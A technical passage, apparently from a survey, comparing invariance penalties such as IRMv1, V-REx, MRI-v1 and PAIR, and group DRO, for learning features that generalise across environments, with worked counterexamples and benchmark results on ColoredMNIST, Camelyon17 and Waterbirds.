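In this example, using the spurious feature harms only the model's confidence. All three predictors in the table choose the class that shape indicates, so each is right 90% of the time in every environment. This failure is much milder than the original ERM failure on ColoredMNIST, but it cannot be detected from test accuracy.

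Kamath and colleagues tested whether real networks behave this way by training them on ColoredMNIST images, with 100 random choices of settings. At the original noise levels, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. At the noise levels of the counterexample, the two did about equally well, whereas the exact solution does worse than ERM. The failure was more visible in a network that processed digit and colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit model.

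### Would the exact constraint be enough?

True IRM gets the right answer in the two-bit example, so the failure there comes from the approximation. Toyota and Fukumizu (2023) prove in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* that solving a version of the exact two-level problem minimises the worst-case loss over all environments that share one fixed relation between the invariant inputs and the label. Their result does not cover IRMv1. It requires the training environments to include all values of the invariant inputs, and the representation to have enough dimensions to preserve them. A much more demanding condition is that any representation that is invariant across the training environments must be invariant across all environments.

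*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows how hard that last condition can be to meet. In the paper's model, the label $y$ is +1 or −1. The invariant features have mean $y\mu_c$, where $\mu_c$ is the same in every environment. The $d_e$ spurious features have mean $y\mu_e$, where $\mu_e$ differs between environments. All the features have normally distributed noise, and the learner sees some mixture of them.

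If the mixture is linear and there are more than $d_e$ training environments, exact IRM recovers the invariant predictor, apart from degenerate cases. If there are $d_e$ environments or fewer and the means are linearly independent, some solution satisfies the constraint exactly, uses spurious features and has a lower loss than the best invariant predictor.

Suppose there are two spurious features with equal noise. In one hospital the label shifts them by 1 and 2, and in another by 2 and 1. Each feature alone is unstable, but their sum shifts by 3 in both hospitals, so the same classifier on the sum is optimal in both and satisfies the IRM penalty. In a third hospital the shifts might be −1 and −2, and the sum would then indicate the wrong label. Each additional environment rules out one more such combination. Images can have many spurious features, and most datasets have only a few environments,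 so image datasets seem unlikely to have enough to rule out every combination.

### A predictor that is invariant only near the training data

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves differently outside the training data. They assume unlimited data from each environment and that all the features are in principle recoverable from the observation. The simplified version of their Theorem 6.1 also sets the variance of the spurious features to 1.

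Around each training mean μ_e and its mirror image −μ_e, they draw a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$, where ε is any number above 1. If the spurious features of an input fall inside one of the balls, the predictor uses only the invariant features. Outside the balls it uses everything, with the coefficients that ERM would choose. Let E be the number of training environments and

$$p=\exp\!\big(-d_e\min(\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big)$$

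The theorem then makes four claims:

- The predictor agrees with the best invariant predictor on at least a fraction 1 − p of the training data, and with ERM on the rest.
- Its gradient penalty is at most of order p², multiplied by a factor that grows with $d_e$ and with the average squared length of the training means.
- If the mean of a new environment is at least $(\sqrt\epsilon+\delta)\sqrt{d_e}$ away from every training mean and mirror image, the predictor agrees with ERM on all but a fraction $q=\frac{2E}{\sqrt\pi\,\delta}e^{-\delta^2}$ of the new data.
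- If, in addition, the new mean points strongly enough against the training means, the error rate is above 0.975 − q. This claim also assumes that ERM's coefficients on the spurious features work reasonably well in each training environment.

With 100 spurious features and ε = 2, p is about 4 in a million. The predictor's advantage in training loss over the invariant one is roughly proportional to p, and its penalty is roughly proportional to p². The λ needed to reject it therefore grows like 1/p, which is about 270,000 here before constants and increases exponentially with the number of spurious features. A large enough λ exists in theory, but a training set of 50,000 examples would on average contain fewer than one outside the balls, and the penalty has nothing to measure without such examples. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to V-REx and several similar methods.

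Kamath and colleagues object that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can memorise where the training data lie. I think the theorem's conditions support this objection for tasks like ColoredMNIST, where every combination of shape and colour occurs in training. If a new environment exactly reverses a training environment, its mean is −μ_e and its data fall inside an existing ball, where the predictor ignores the spurious features and does well.

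The required shift is also large. With 100 spurious features, ε = 2 and δ = 2, the new mean has to be about 34 standard deviations from every training mean, or 3.4 per feature if the shift is spread evenly. The bound is conservative, so smaller shifts may be enough. The theorem proves that such a predictor exists but doesn't show that gradient descent finds it. The objection is weaker for collections of photographs from different places or in different styles, where environments may well have little overlap.

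### Similar environments and low loss

A low training loss can also keep the IRMv1 penalty small, whatever features produce it. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove this in their Theorem 3.1. Let $R_e(w)$ be the loss in environment e when all outputs are multiplied by w. Suppose that the loss is never negative and that its slope changes by at most L per unit of w. If the training losses add up to at most δ, then

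$$|R_e'(w)|^2\le 2L\delta\quad\text{for every training environment } e$$

A downhill step of length $|R_e'|/L$ lowers the loss by at least $|R_e'|^2/(2L)$. The loss is at most δ and cannot fall below zero, so this reduction is at most δ.

Yoshida and Slavakis conclude that when training environments are very similar, a spurious feature can give a low loss in all of them and so count as invariant under the penalty. This is correct, but their theorem supports only part of it, because the bound doesn't depend on how similar the environments are. For the ERM predictor in the original two-bit task, the bound on the squared slope is about 0.5, while the actual value is below 0.002 in each environment. The penalty is small there because the environments are similar, which is also why the critical weight was higher in linear regression. The bound is informative only when the loss is close to zero,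 as it is for a network that fits every training example.

Their remedy has two steps. They first square the gradient for each example and then average, where IRMv1 averages and then squares:

$$J_e=\mathbb E_e\big[\,|\nabla_w\,\ell(w\cdot\Phi(x),y)|^2\,\big]\quad\text{at } w=1$$

Opposite errors can no longer cancel. $J_e$ is also linear in the data distribution, so a weighted combination of the $J_e$ is the penalty for a mixture of environments, and negative weights extrapolate beyond the training environments. Their method mm-IRMv1 penalises the largest combination whose weights add up to 1 and are no smaller than a chosen minimum. With two environments and a minimum of −1, this penalty is twice the larger $J_e$ minus the smaller. A second method, v-IRMv1, penalises both the sum of the $J_e$ and their variance.

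The extrapolation is essential. In the original two-bit task with squared loss, $J_e$ is 0.19 for the invariant predictor in both environments, but only 0.10 and 0.18 for the ERM predictor, so adding up the new penalties would favour colour. With weights of 2 and −1, the ERM predictor's penalty is 0.26 and the invariant predictor's is 0.19. Because the invariant predictor's penalty is still above zero, a large λ also pushes a good model's outputs towards zero.

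Yoshida and Slavakis tested this on a linear problem with five invariant variables, five spurious variables and two training environments. They made the environments progressively more similar. The invariant coefficients should all be 1 and the spurious ones 0. The table gives the mean squared error for each group of coefficients.

| Noise scale in the two environments | Invariant coefficients, IRMv1 | Invariant coefficients, mm-IRMv1 | Spurious coefficients, IRMv1 | Spurious coefficients, mm-IRMv1 |
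|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 | 1.01 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The middle row shows a large improvement. In the top row, the standard deviations exceed the differences. In the bottom row, where the environments are most alike and the method is most needed, the error on the invariant coefficients is 1.01, which is no better than the error from setting them all to zero.

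The gains on images were smaller. With a ResNet-18 on ColoredMNIST, test accuracy was 64.7% for IRMv1, 68.1% for v-IRMv1 and 66.8% for mm-IRMv1. During the last 50 epochs, the IRMv1 model's penalty was close to zero, yet it did worse on the test environment than the two new versions, whose IRMv1 penalties were higher. On PACS, a collection of images in several styles, ERM reached 76.7%, slightly above every invariance method in the comparison.

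### Changing how the penalty measures distance

For squared loss, IRMv1 is one of several ways to measure how far a classifier w is from $w_e$, the best linear classifier for environment e. Let φ be a representation with several components, and let $G_e=\mathbb E_e[\varphi\varphi^\top]$ be its Gram matrix, which records how large the components are and how much they overlap. Three candidates are

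$$\|w-w_e\|^2,\qquad \|G_e^{1/2}(w-w_e)\|^2,\qquad \|G_e(w-w_e)\|^2$$

Arjovsky and colleagues rejected the plain distance on the left because, in their example, it jumps exactly where the representation becomes invariant and falls towards zero as the representation scales up the spurious variable. They chose the version on the right, which is the IRMv1 penalty up to a constant factor.

*On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization* (Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues, 2021) proposes the middle penalty and calls the method IRMv2. This penalty equals the extra loss in environment e from using w instead of $w_e$, so it is directly comparable to the loss. IRMv2 also replaces the fixed classifier with the best one for the pooled data, which has a closed form.

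In the linear version of Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, with more than $d_e$ non-degenerate environments, a classifier that is optimal in all of them is guaranteed to either ignore the spurious features or always output zero. In the ball construction, the Gram matrix is close to singular, meaning that the representation hardly varies in some directions. IRMv1 gives errors in those directions very little weight.

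But the new penalty doesn't remove either counterexample. Khezeli and colleagues prove that the IRMv1 penalty lies between the IRMv2 penalty times the smallest eigenvalue of $G_e$ and the IRMv2 penalty times the largest. If no eigenvalue is zero, one penalty is zero exactly when the other is. The colour-based solution to the two-bit problem, treated as a representation with one component, has zero penalty under both.

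The ball construction does only slightly worse under IRMv2. Its spurious coefficients matter for a fraction p of the training data, so they can account for an extra loss of roughly order p, which is larger than p² but still tiny.

Experimental results were also mixed on three small linear test problems. Most invariance methods solved the regression problem. Only IRMv2 did better than guessing on a classification problem modelled on cows and camels, but it failed on the third problem, where only IRMv1 succeeded.

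### Comparing environments directly

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, locate the flaw in the fact that IRMv1 checks each environment separately. Its condition for squared loss says that E[fY] equals E[f²] within an environment. Both sides can change from one environment to the next, so satisfying the condition everywhere does not make anything the same everywhere. Their alternative, MRI-v1, requires one quantity to match across environments:

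$$\mathbb E_{e_1}[f(X)\,Y]=\mathbb E_{e_2}[f(X)\,Y]$$

In the two-bit problem, E[fY] is $aw_1+b_ew_2$. Because $b_e$ differs between the two environments, E[fY] can be equal in both only if $w_2$ is zero, whatever α is. The colour-based solution that satisfied IRMv1 has E[fY] values of 0.70 and 0.67, so its penalty is positive and a large enough λ rules it out.

For a linear model, the MRI-v1 condition is also linear, so the squared-loss objective has a single minimum. In a small regression example, gradient descent on MRI-v1 reached the invariant solution from every starting point that Huh and Baidya tried. With IRMv1, it failed to reach that solution from most starting points.

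MRI-v1 provably removes all spurious features from a linear predictor if there are more training environments than spurious features, and if the average products of those features with the label are in general position. This result needs as many environments as the linear result of Rosenfeld and colleagues, but it does not need normally distributed noise. In the example with two hospitals, the sum of the two features has the same average product with the label in both hospitals, so MRI-v1 allows it too.

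Huh and Baidya's experiments on a ColoredMNIST variant with less label noise look much like the two-bit counterexample. They trained the oracle in the table on data in which colour carried no information about the label. For IRMv1 and MRI-v1, they used an augmented Lagrangian, an optimisation method that enforces a constraint gradually without needing a very large λ.

| | Training loss | Test loss | Test accuracy |
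|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.13 | 0.73 | 80% |
| IRMv1 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 91% |
| MRI-v1 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 90% |
| Oracle | 0.22 | 0.24 | 94% |

IRMv1 and MRI-v1 are equally accurate, but the IRMv1 model's loss nearly triples in the test environment, which suggests that its confidence still depends on colour. When an ordinary penalty term replaced the augmented Lagrangian, IRMv1 often collapsed to outputting zero for every input. At the original noise levels, where the two-bit analysis reveals no problem with the IRMv1 condition, the two methods reached 66% and 65% accuracy.

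MRI-v1's direct comparison requires stronger assumptions, namely that the label proportions and the distribution of the invariant features are the same in every environment. If one hospital has more hard-to-read scans, a perfectly invariant model can have a different E[fY] there, which raises its penalty.

V-REx has a similar weakness because it requires equal losses across environments. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) describes a case where the invariant features shift between environments and some of their values predict the label less reliably than others. The invariant classifier then has unequal losses, so V-REx does not learn it, no matter how much data is available.

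Overlap between environments also matters. Huh and Baidya found that neither IRMv1 nor MRI-v1 significantly outperformed ERM on VLCS or Terra Incognita, two photographic benchmarks whose environments have little in common.

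## Why are penalties weakened in practice, and what does training then find?

A strong penalty makes it harder for gradient descent to reach the invariant solution, even when the penalty singles out that solution. Developers therefore weaken the penalty, either for part of training or throughout. Zhang and colleagues describe the usual penalties as too strong to optimise reliably, yet too weak to stop a network from relying on the spurious feature.

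### Training from scratch under a strong penalty

Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on ColoredMNIST with nine methods, including IRMv1, V-REx and Fishr. For each method they tried five penalty weights, from 1,000 to 100,000 for IRMv1 and V-REx, and kept the weight and stopping point with the best test accuracy. This favours the methods, since a developer would not have the test data. All nine methods still failed at every weight when training started from random parameters. IRMv1 reached 54.0% and V-REx 53.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

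The proposed explanation for the failure comes from plots of the penalty in the two-bit task. A newly initialised network outputs values close to zero for every image, and the plotted penalties are very small near zero. Training therefore starts next to a solution that satisfies the penalty without predicting anything.

The two-bit version of the original task shows how strong this trap is for IRMv1. At λ = 10,000, the total objective, summed over the two environments, is 1.0 for always outputting zero and 0.75 for the invariant predictor. On the straight line between them, a shape-based predictor with outputs half the right size has a loss of 0.81 and a weighted penalty of 78. The penalty is large because doubling the outputs would lower the loss in both environments. The easiest path around this barrier follows a narrow, curved ravine and still rises to about 2.1. A local minimum lies right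 beside the starting point, where the outputs are about 0.0001.

V-REx has no such barrier in the two-bit task. Any predictor that uses only shape has the same loss in both environments, however large its outputs, so the penalty stays at zero along the path from the zero predictor to the invariant one. V-REx still failed from random initialisation, so something else in real networks must contribute to the failure.

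### Switching the penalty on late

The usual remedy is to pretrain with ERM. The developer sets λ to zero and trains for a chosen number of epochs (passes through the training data), then raises λ to its full value and continues training. In penalty annealing, a more flexible version, λ starts at zero or a small value and rises gradually or in one jump. Zhang and colleagues report that most inventors of these methods rely on a procedure like this.

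While λ is zero, the network learns colour, which the penalty then has to remove. Pretraining without the penalty still works better than applying it from the start. With the best number of pretraining epochs, IRMv1 reached 68.9% and V-REx 69.3%, compared with 72.1% for an oracle network trained without the colour cue.

The two-bit task suggests why pretraining helps IRMv1. The ERM predictor lies on the far side of the barrier, and the floor of the ravine leads from there to the invariant predictor. Along this route, at λ = 10,000, the weighted penalty falls from 36 to zero, while the loss rises only from 0.44 to 0.75.

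But the amount of pretraining has a large and inconsistent effect. Zhang and colleagues tried 50 to 250 epochs in steps of 50, and for some methods too much pretraining lowered test accuracy by more than 20 points. IGA, which penalises differences between the environments' gradients, stayed at 50.7% even with the best number of epochs.

Their landscape plots show several obstacles between the ERM solution and the invariant one. In some places the route climbs. In others, the invariant solution lies at the bottom of a long, steep-sided ravine, where gradient descent tends to bounce between the walls and make little progress along the floor. They conclude that the effect of pretraining for a given number of epochs is essentially unpredictable.

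For IRMv1, the plots combine two problems. The training environments are (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3), and with so little noise in the shape, the IRMv1 penalty is also zero at the colour-based solution from the two-bit counterexample. That solution's weights, 0.625 and 0.331, are very close to the ERM predictor's 0.665 and 0.281. The nearest zero-penalty point after pretraining is therefore the wrong one, and a better optimiser would only reach it faster.

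### What happens when training starts at the right solution?

The earlier experiment, in which networks that started out using shape drifted back towards colour, tests the other half of the dilemma. The six methods were IRMv1, V-REx, IGA, Fishr, CLOvE (which penalises miscalibrated confidence) and spectral decoupling (which penalises large outputs). The largest λ in the search range was 1,000 for spectral decoupling and 100,000 for the others. Zhang and colleagues left out two other methods because accuracy dropped too quickly, and a third because it never learned the task.

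Test accuracy, which is all they plot, cannot show whether the penalty was too weak or had spurious solutions of its own. The missing measurement is the total objective at the start and at the end, split into loss and penalty:

- If the total fell while the penalty rose, λ was too small. It would have had to exceed at least the drop in loss divided by the rise in penalty.
- If the total fell and the penalty did not rise, the penalty failed to detect the reliance on colour, and no λ would have helped.
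- If the total rose, the optimiser left a better solution for a worse one, perhaps because its steps were too large.

The first case looks unlikely for IRMv1, judging by the two-bit task. With unlimited data, the invariant predictor has a lower total loss than the ERM predictor once λ exceeds about 87, and the experiment used λ = 100,000.

Each training environment had 25,000 images, however, and in a sample of that size, chance alone gives the exact invariant predictor an average penalty of about 0.000015 in the two-bit task. At λ = 100,000 this adds 1.5 to the total, twice the predictor's loss. Training can then lower the total substantially by moving away from the correct solution and fitting the noise in the penalty. A network with hundreds of thousands of parameters can fit this noise in many ways, including by memorising images. Memorising also lowers the training loss, and Yoshida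 and Slavakis proved that a low enough training loss forces the IRMv1 penalty to be small.

### Building the features before applying the penalty

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose first giving the network a wide range of features, so that the penalty is needed only to select among them. Their algorithm, called rich feature construction or Bonsai, has a discovery stage and a synthesis stage.

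Discovery starts with ordinary training, stopped before the network overfits. The algorithm splits the training examples into those this first network got right and those it got wrong. A second network, trained from scratch, minimises the loss on whichever group has the higher loss. On ColoredMNIST, the first network relies on colour, so a rule based on colour would be right on every example in one group and wrong on every example in the other. Shape matches the label about 75% of the time in both groups, so the second network has to learn shape. Further rounds add new groups in the same way.

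In the synthesis stage, a single new network learns to reproduce the predictions of all the earlier ones. It has one linear output layer for each earlier network, and these layers share one internal representation, which must therefore contain every discovered feature. The developer then either trains with the penalty from this starting point or freezes the representation and trains only a new output layer.

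The table shows test accuracy on ColoredMNIST. Zhang and colleagues again chose the settings by looking at test accuracy.

| Starting point | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx | IGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 27.3 ± 0.4 | 54.0 ± 2.4 | 53.1 ± 2.0 | 51.8 ± 2.1 |
| ERM pretraining | 27.3 ± 0.4 | 68.9 ± 1.1 | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 50.7 ± 4.2 |
| Rich features | 43.4 ± 2.8 | 66.5 ± 1.5 | 70.3 ± 0.4 | 69.4 ± 0.7 |
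| Frozen rich features | 35.6 ± 1.2 | 69.9 ± 0.6 | 69.9 ± 0.4 | 70.0 ± 0.8 |

For IRMv1 the gain over well-tuned pretraining is only one point, but the developer no longer has to guess the number of pretraining epochs. Freezing helps IRMv1 by 3.4 points, which fits the finding that the penalty cannot hold a network in place when all its parameters are trainable. The penalty is still necessary, because ERM on the same frozen features gets only 35.6%.

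The algorithm does not assume that the second feature it finds is the right one. Zhang and colleagues checked this on a version of the task where shape predicts the label better than colour does. A rival method that makes this assumption fell from 70.9% on the original task to 51.0%, while the six penalties on frozen rich features scored between 71.9% and 84.0%.

They also tested the algorithm on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals, where the task is to detect tumours. They trained the network on 302,436 images from three hospitals and tested it on images from a fourth. The results below are averages over five runs, with settings chosen using held-out images from the training hospitals.

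| Starting point | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training or ERM pretraining | 66.6 ± 9.8 | 68.6 ± 6.8 | 69.1 ± 8.1 |
| Rich features | 72.8 ± 3.2 | 71.6 ± 4.2 | 73.4 ± 3.3 |
| Frozen rich features | 78.2 ± 2.6 | 78.0 ± 2.1 | 77.9 ± 2.7 |

On Camelyon17, frozen rich features raise accuracy by about nine points or more and make the runs much more consistent. Accuracy also changes smoothly with λ, whereas after ERM pretraining it changes erratically. But the penalties add nothing, since ERM does just as well on the same features. The improvement comes from the representation, so this result supports learning more features rather than adding invariance penalties.

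A third round of discovery lowered IRMv1's accuracy from 78.0% to 72.7%. The third network reached only 61.8% on its own, and the shared representation had to accommodate its weaker features.

### Why a fixed weight can miss the wanted solution

Chen and colleagues treat the same dilemma as a conflict between two objectives. They measured the angle between the gradient of the average loss and the gradient of the penalty over the 50 epochs after pretraining. The two gradients conflicted for every penalty they tried, at a range of weights. This is expected, because the pretrained network is close to a minimum of the loss, so almost any step that lowers the penalty raises the loss.

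A fixed λ settles the conflict by adding the two terms, which, as noted earlier, puts some compromises out of reach. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a small example. Let the loss be cos x and the penalty sin x, with x between 0 and π/2. Suppose a developer wants the lowest loss for which the penalty is at most 0.5. The answer is x = π/6, where the loss is about 0.87. The weighted sum is

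$$\cos x+\lambda\sin x$$

This function is concave over the whole range, so its minimum is always at one of the two ends, and no value of λ puts it at π/6. If λ is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the loss is 0 and the penalty is 1. If λ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where the loss is 1 and the penalty is 0.

On a graph of loss against penalty, the possible solutions form a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin. Minimising a weighted sum amounts to moving a straight line up from the origin until it first touches the curve, and it can touch this curve only at the ends. The minimiser can skip the invariant solution in the same way as λ rises.

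Chen and colleagues' method, Pareto invariant risk minimisation (PAIR), changes both the objectives and how they are combined. Its objectives are the average loss, the IRMv1 penalty and the V-REx penalty. The V-REx penalty rules out the colour-based solutions that IRMv1 allows in the two-bit task. Chen and colleagues prove that the predictors satisfying both penalties' conditions across all environments of that task are exactly those that satisfy the original IRM constraint. They keep IRMv1 because the V-REx penalty gives a weaker signal when the training environments are similar. In their tests on ColoredMNIST, V-REx lost accuracy faster than IRMv1 as the two environments became more alike.

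The optimiser first trains with the loss alone, as in ERM pretraining. In the second phase it chooses new weights at every step, guided by a preference that the developer sets in advance. The default preference is 1 for the loss, 10¹⁰ for the IRMv1 penalty and 10¹² for the V-REx penalty. The optimiser aims for a point where each term multiplied by its preference gives the same number, so these values give the penalties almost absolute priority. At each step it

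1. computes the gradient of each term;
2. works out which direction would bring the three products closer to equality;
3. solves a small linear programme for the non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that best match this direction without raising the term that is furthest from its target;
4. updates the network with the weighted gradient.

Calculating all the gradients for a large network takes a lot of compute, so Chen and colleagues also tried setting the weights from the final classifier's gradients alone. This version worked at least as well, and the table gives its results. The second column uses the noise levels of the two-bit counterexample, where the best possible accuracy is 90%.

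| | Original ColoredMNIST | Less noise in the shape |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1 ± 0.9 | 73.3 ± 0.9 |
| IRMv1 | 67.3 ± 1.9 | 76.8 ± 3.2 |
| V-REx | 68.6 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 1.3 |
| Both penalties, fixed weights | 65.8 ± 2.9 | 81.6 ± 2.0 |
| Both penalties, PAIR | 69.2 ± 0.7 | 83.7 ± 1.2 |
| Oracle | 72.2 ± 0.2 | 86.5 ± 0.3 |

Changing the weights during training improves on fixed weights by 3.4 and 2.1 points. But PAIR gains less than a point over V-REx alone in either column, which is within the variation between runs. Most of the improvement over IRMv1 in the second column therefore comes from using a better penalty.

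On six real-world datasets from the WILDS benchmark, PAIR had the best average rank of nine methods, at 2.17. The same penalties with fixed weights averaged 4.00, ERM 4.50 and IRMv1 7.67. ERM beat PAIR on two of the six. Chen and colleagues suspect that small batches give noisy estimates of the penalties, which would distort the penalty weights an optimiser sets from them. On the WILDS dataset Camelyon17, PAIR reached 74.0%, with a standard deviation of 7 points.

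They apply the same preference when choosing which trained model to keep. Their rule, PAIR-s, considers the loss and penalty values as well as validation accuracy. For IRMv1 on ColoredMNIST, it raised accuracy in the reversed environment from 9.9% to 24.2%, still far worse than guessing, and lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 points in the other two environments. The section on detection covers the separate problem of choosing models without test data.

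### Letting the penalty weight adapt

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a developer with a firm requirement should state it as a constraint, P ≤ ε, and let the training process find λ. The simplest way is to start λ at zero and update it after each step by

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(P(\theta)-\varepsilon)\big)$$

Here η is a step size. The weight rises while the penalty is above the limit ε and falls while it is below. With a damped version of this update, Ramirez and colleagues found the right answer to the cosine example at every limit they tested. The undamped version does not converge for that example.

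They also compared tuning the step size with tuning a fixed weight. The task was to classify examples while keeping the average predicted probability of one class at 70% or more. Of 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude, none hit the target, and the closest one that met the requirement had an accuracy of 74%. With the same 20 values as step sizes, 15 runs hit the target, with an accuracy of 84%. They concede that a finer search might find a suitable fixed weight. The extra computing time was about 5% per run.

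None of their experiments involves an invariance penalty, and applying the method to one takes care. The IRMv1 penalty is a squared gradient, so its slope is zero wherever the penalty is zero. If ε is zero, no finite λ can in general hold the network at a point that satisfies the constraint, and λ keeps growing. Huh and Baidya avoided this in their augmented Lagrangian by constraining the quantity itself instead of its square.

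Another option is to set the limit ε to a small positive value, which can be chosen from the sampling noise. In the two-bit task with 25,000 images per environment, the invariant predictor's measured penalty averages 0.000015. With that as the limit and unlimited data, the best predictor would give colour a weight of about 0.06, a tenth of its weight in the ERM predictor. Such a limit is easier to interpret than a λ of 10,000. But a constraint cannot exclude a spurious solution that meets it, and Ramirez and colleagues themselves warn that a constraint satisfied in training may not hold on new data.

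Earlier methods adapt the penalty weights in narrower ways. *Regularization Penalty Optimization for Addressing Data Quality Variance in OoD Algorithms* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) gives each environment its own IRMv1 weight, larger for environments with more data and smaller for those with noisy labels. It derives the formula for regression on a single variable and uses it as a rule of thumb elsewhere. *M-HOF-Opt* (2024) uses feedback to keep each penalty below a set point, which it lowers as training proceeds. Instead of adapting the weights, *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025) looks for a better starting point by randomly perturbing the network's parameters early in training until it finds values where the gradients of all the environments agree.

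*Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (Wang, Lai and Zhong, 2025) is the most direct application to IRM. A second network takes the main network's parameters as input and outputs λ. It trains to maximize the weighted penalty, while the main network trains to minimize the total. Compared with IRM at a fixed λ, the learned λ raised accuracy in the worst test environment from 64.3% to 66.7% on satellite data and from 74.1% to 75.5% on face photographs, with standard deviations of around 2 points. The largest gain was on house prices, where the worst-case squared error fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

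This scheme has no target level like ε. The second network's updates raise λ as long as any penalty remains, but the main network can lower it without becoming more invariant, because λ depends on the main network's parameters. The convergence proof relies on step sizes that shrink so fast that the parameters can travel only a limited total distance. It therefore shows that the parameters settle, but not that they settle at a good solution. The method also keeps the usual annealing phase, and in the simulation experiments λ started to adapt only at epoch 2,001.

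## What happens when a network can fit every training example?

Group DRO needs extra regularisation because a large network can bring the loss near zero in every group, whichever features it uses. Invariance penalties have the same weakness.

If training brings a nonnegative loss to zero on every example, every environment has the same loss, so the V-REx variance is zero. If the loss is smooth, the IRMv1 gradient is zero too, by a bound that Yoshida and Slavakis proved for low training losses.

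Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022) prove in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* that any network that fits every training example is a global minimum of the IRMv1 objective for every λ. Such a network also satisfies the original IRM constraint.

Classification networks can approach zero loss but never reach it, because the logistic loss is positive for any finite output. For a correct output of size z, the loss is about $e^{-z}$, and its derivative with respect to the output scale has magnitude about $z e^{-z}$. If every example has a loss of 0.001, the IRMv1 penalty at λ = 10,000 adds about 0.48 per environment. At a loss of 0.00001, it adds about 0.0001. The penalty therefore becomes negligible once the network fits the data closely enough, even when λ is very large.

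Label noise makes the problem worse. On ColoredMNIST, a network that uses only shape cannot fit the flipped labels, so its logistic loss is at least 0.56 per environment. A network that memorises the training images can bring both loss and penalty close to zero, which gives it a lower total than the invariant solution at every λ.

Lin and colleagues trained networks on ColoredMNIST by ERM and measured an invariance penalty without applying it. They also measured the share of test predictions that depended on colour. The penalty rose while the networks learned colour, then fell to zero as they memorised the images, but 60 to 70% of predictions still depended on colour. The penalty fell to zero sooner in larger networks and with less data. When they applied penalties during training, using 10,000 or 20,000 images, the penalties also fell to zero, and 20 to 40% of predictions still depended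 on colour.

### Group DRO with and without strong regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets, each with a known spurious attribute:

- **Waterbirds** has 4,795 training photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. The smallest of the four groups, waterbirds on land, has 56 examples.
- **CelebA** has 162,770 photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell blond from dark hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. The smallest of the four groups, blond men, has 1,387 examples.
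- **MultiNLI** has 206,175 sentence pairs. The model judges whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are correlated with contradiction. The smallest of the six groups, entailed sentences with a negation word, has 1,521 examples.

They fine-tuned ResNet50, an image network, on the first two datasets and BERT, a language model, on the third. The strong regularisation was either early stopping or a large ℓ2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared parameters. For ResNet50, they raised the ℓ2 coefficient from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

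| Regularisation and dataset | Average test, ERM | Average test, group DRO | Worst-group training, ERM | Worst-group training, group DRO | Worst-group test, ERM | Worst-group test, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, Waterbirds | 97.3 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard, CelebA | 94.8 | 94.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Standard, MultiNLI | 82.5 | 82.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
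| Strong ℓ2, Waterbirds | 95.7 | 96.6 | 35.7 | 97.5 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Strong ℓ2, CelebA | 95.8 | 93.5 | 40.4 | 93.4 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping, Waterbirds | 93.8 | 93.2 | 7.1 | 74.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping, CelebA | 94.6 | 91.8 | 14.2 | 85.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping, MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 78.6 | 83.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard regularisation, ERM and group DRO both fit even the worst group almost perfectly in training. Group DRO then has the same worst-group test accuracy as ERM on CelebA and is less than a point better on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, however, it is 17 points better, although both networks classify every training image correctly. Solutions that fit the training data equally well can still generalise differently, and the training method can affect which one the network reaches.

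Strong regularisation lowers ERM's accuracy on the worst group. A network that can no longer fit every training example must misclassify some, and ERM keeps the average loss low by concentrating those errors in the smallest group. With the strong ℓ2 penalty on Waterbirds, ERM classifies only 35.7% of that group's training examples correctly. Group DRO minimises the worst group's loss instead of the average, so the same penalty raises its worst-group test accuracy from 76.9% to 84.6%. On CelebA, the increase is from 41.1% to 86.7%.

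MultiNLI is an exception for the ℓ2 penalty. Early stopping raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%, but a stronger ℓ2 penalty on BERT left worst-group accuracy the same or lowered it. Developers therefore cannot assume that a regulariser that works on an image network will also work on a language model.

Small groups can still overfit after regularisation. In the Waterbirds model with the strong ℓ2 penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a constant to each group's loss before taking the maximum:

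$$\min_\theta\max_g\Big\{R_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\}$$

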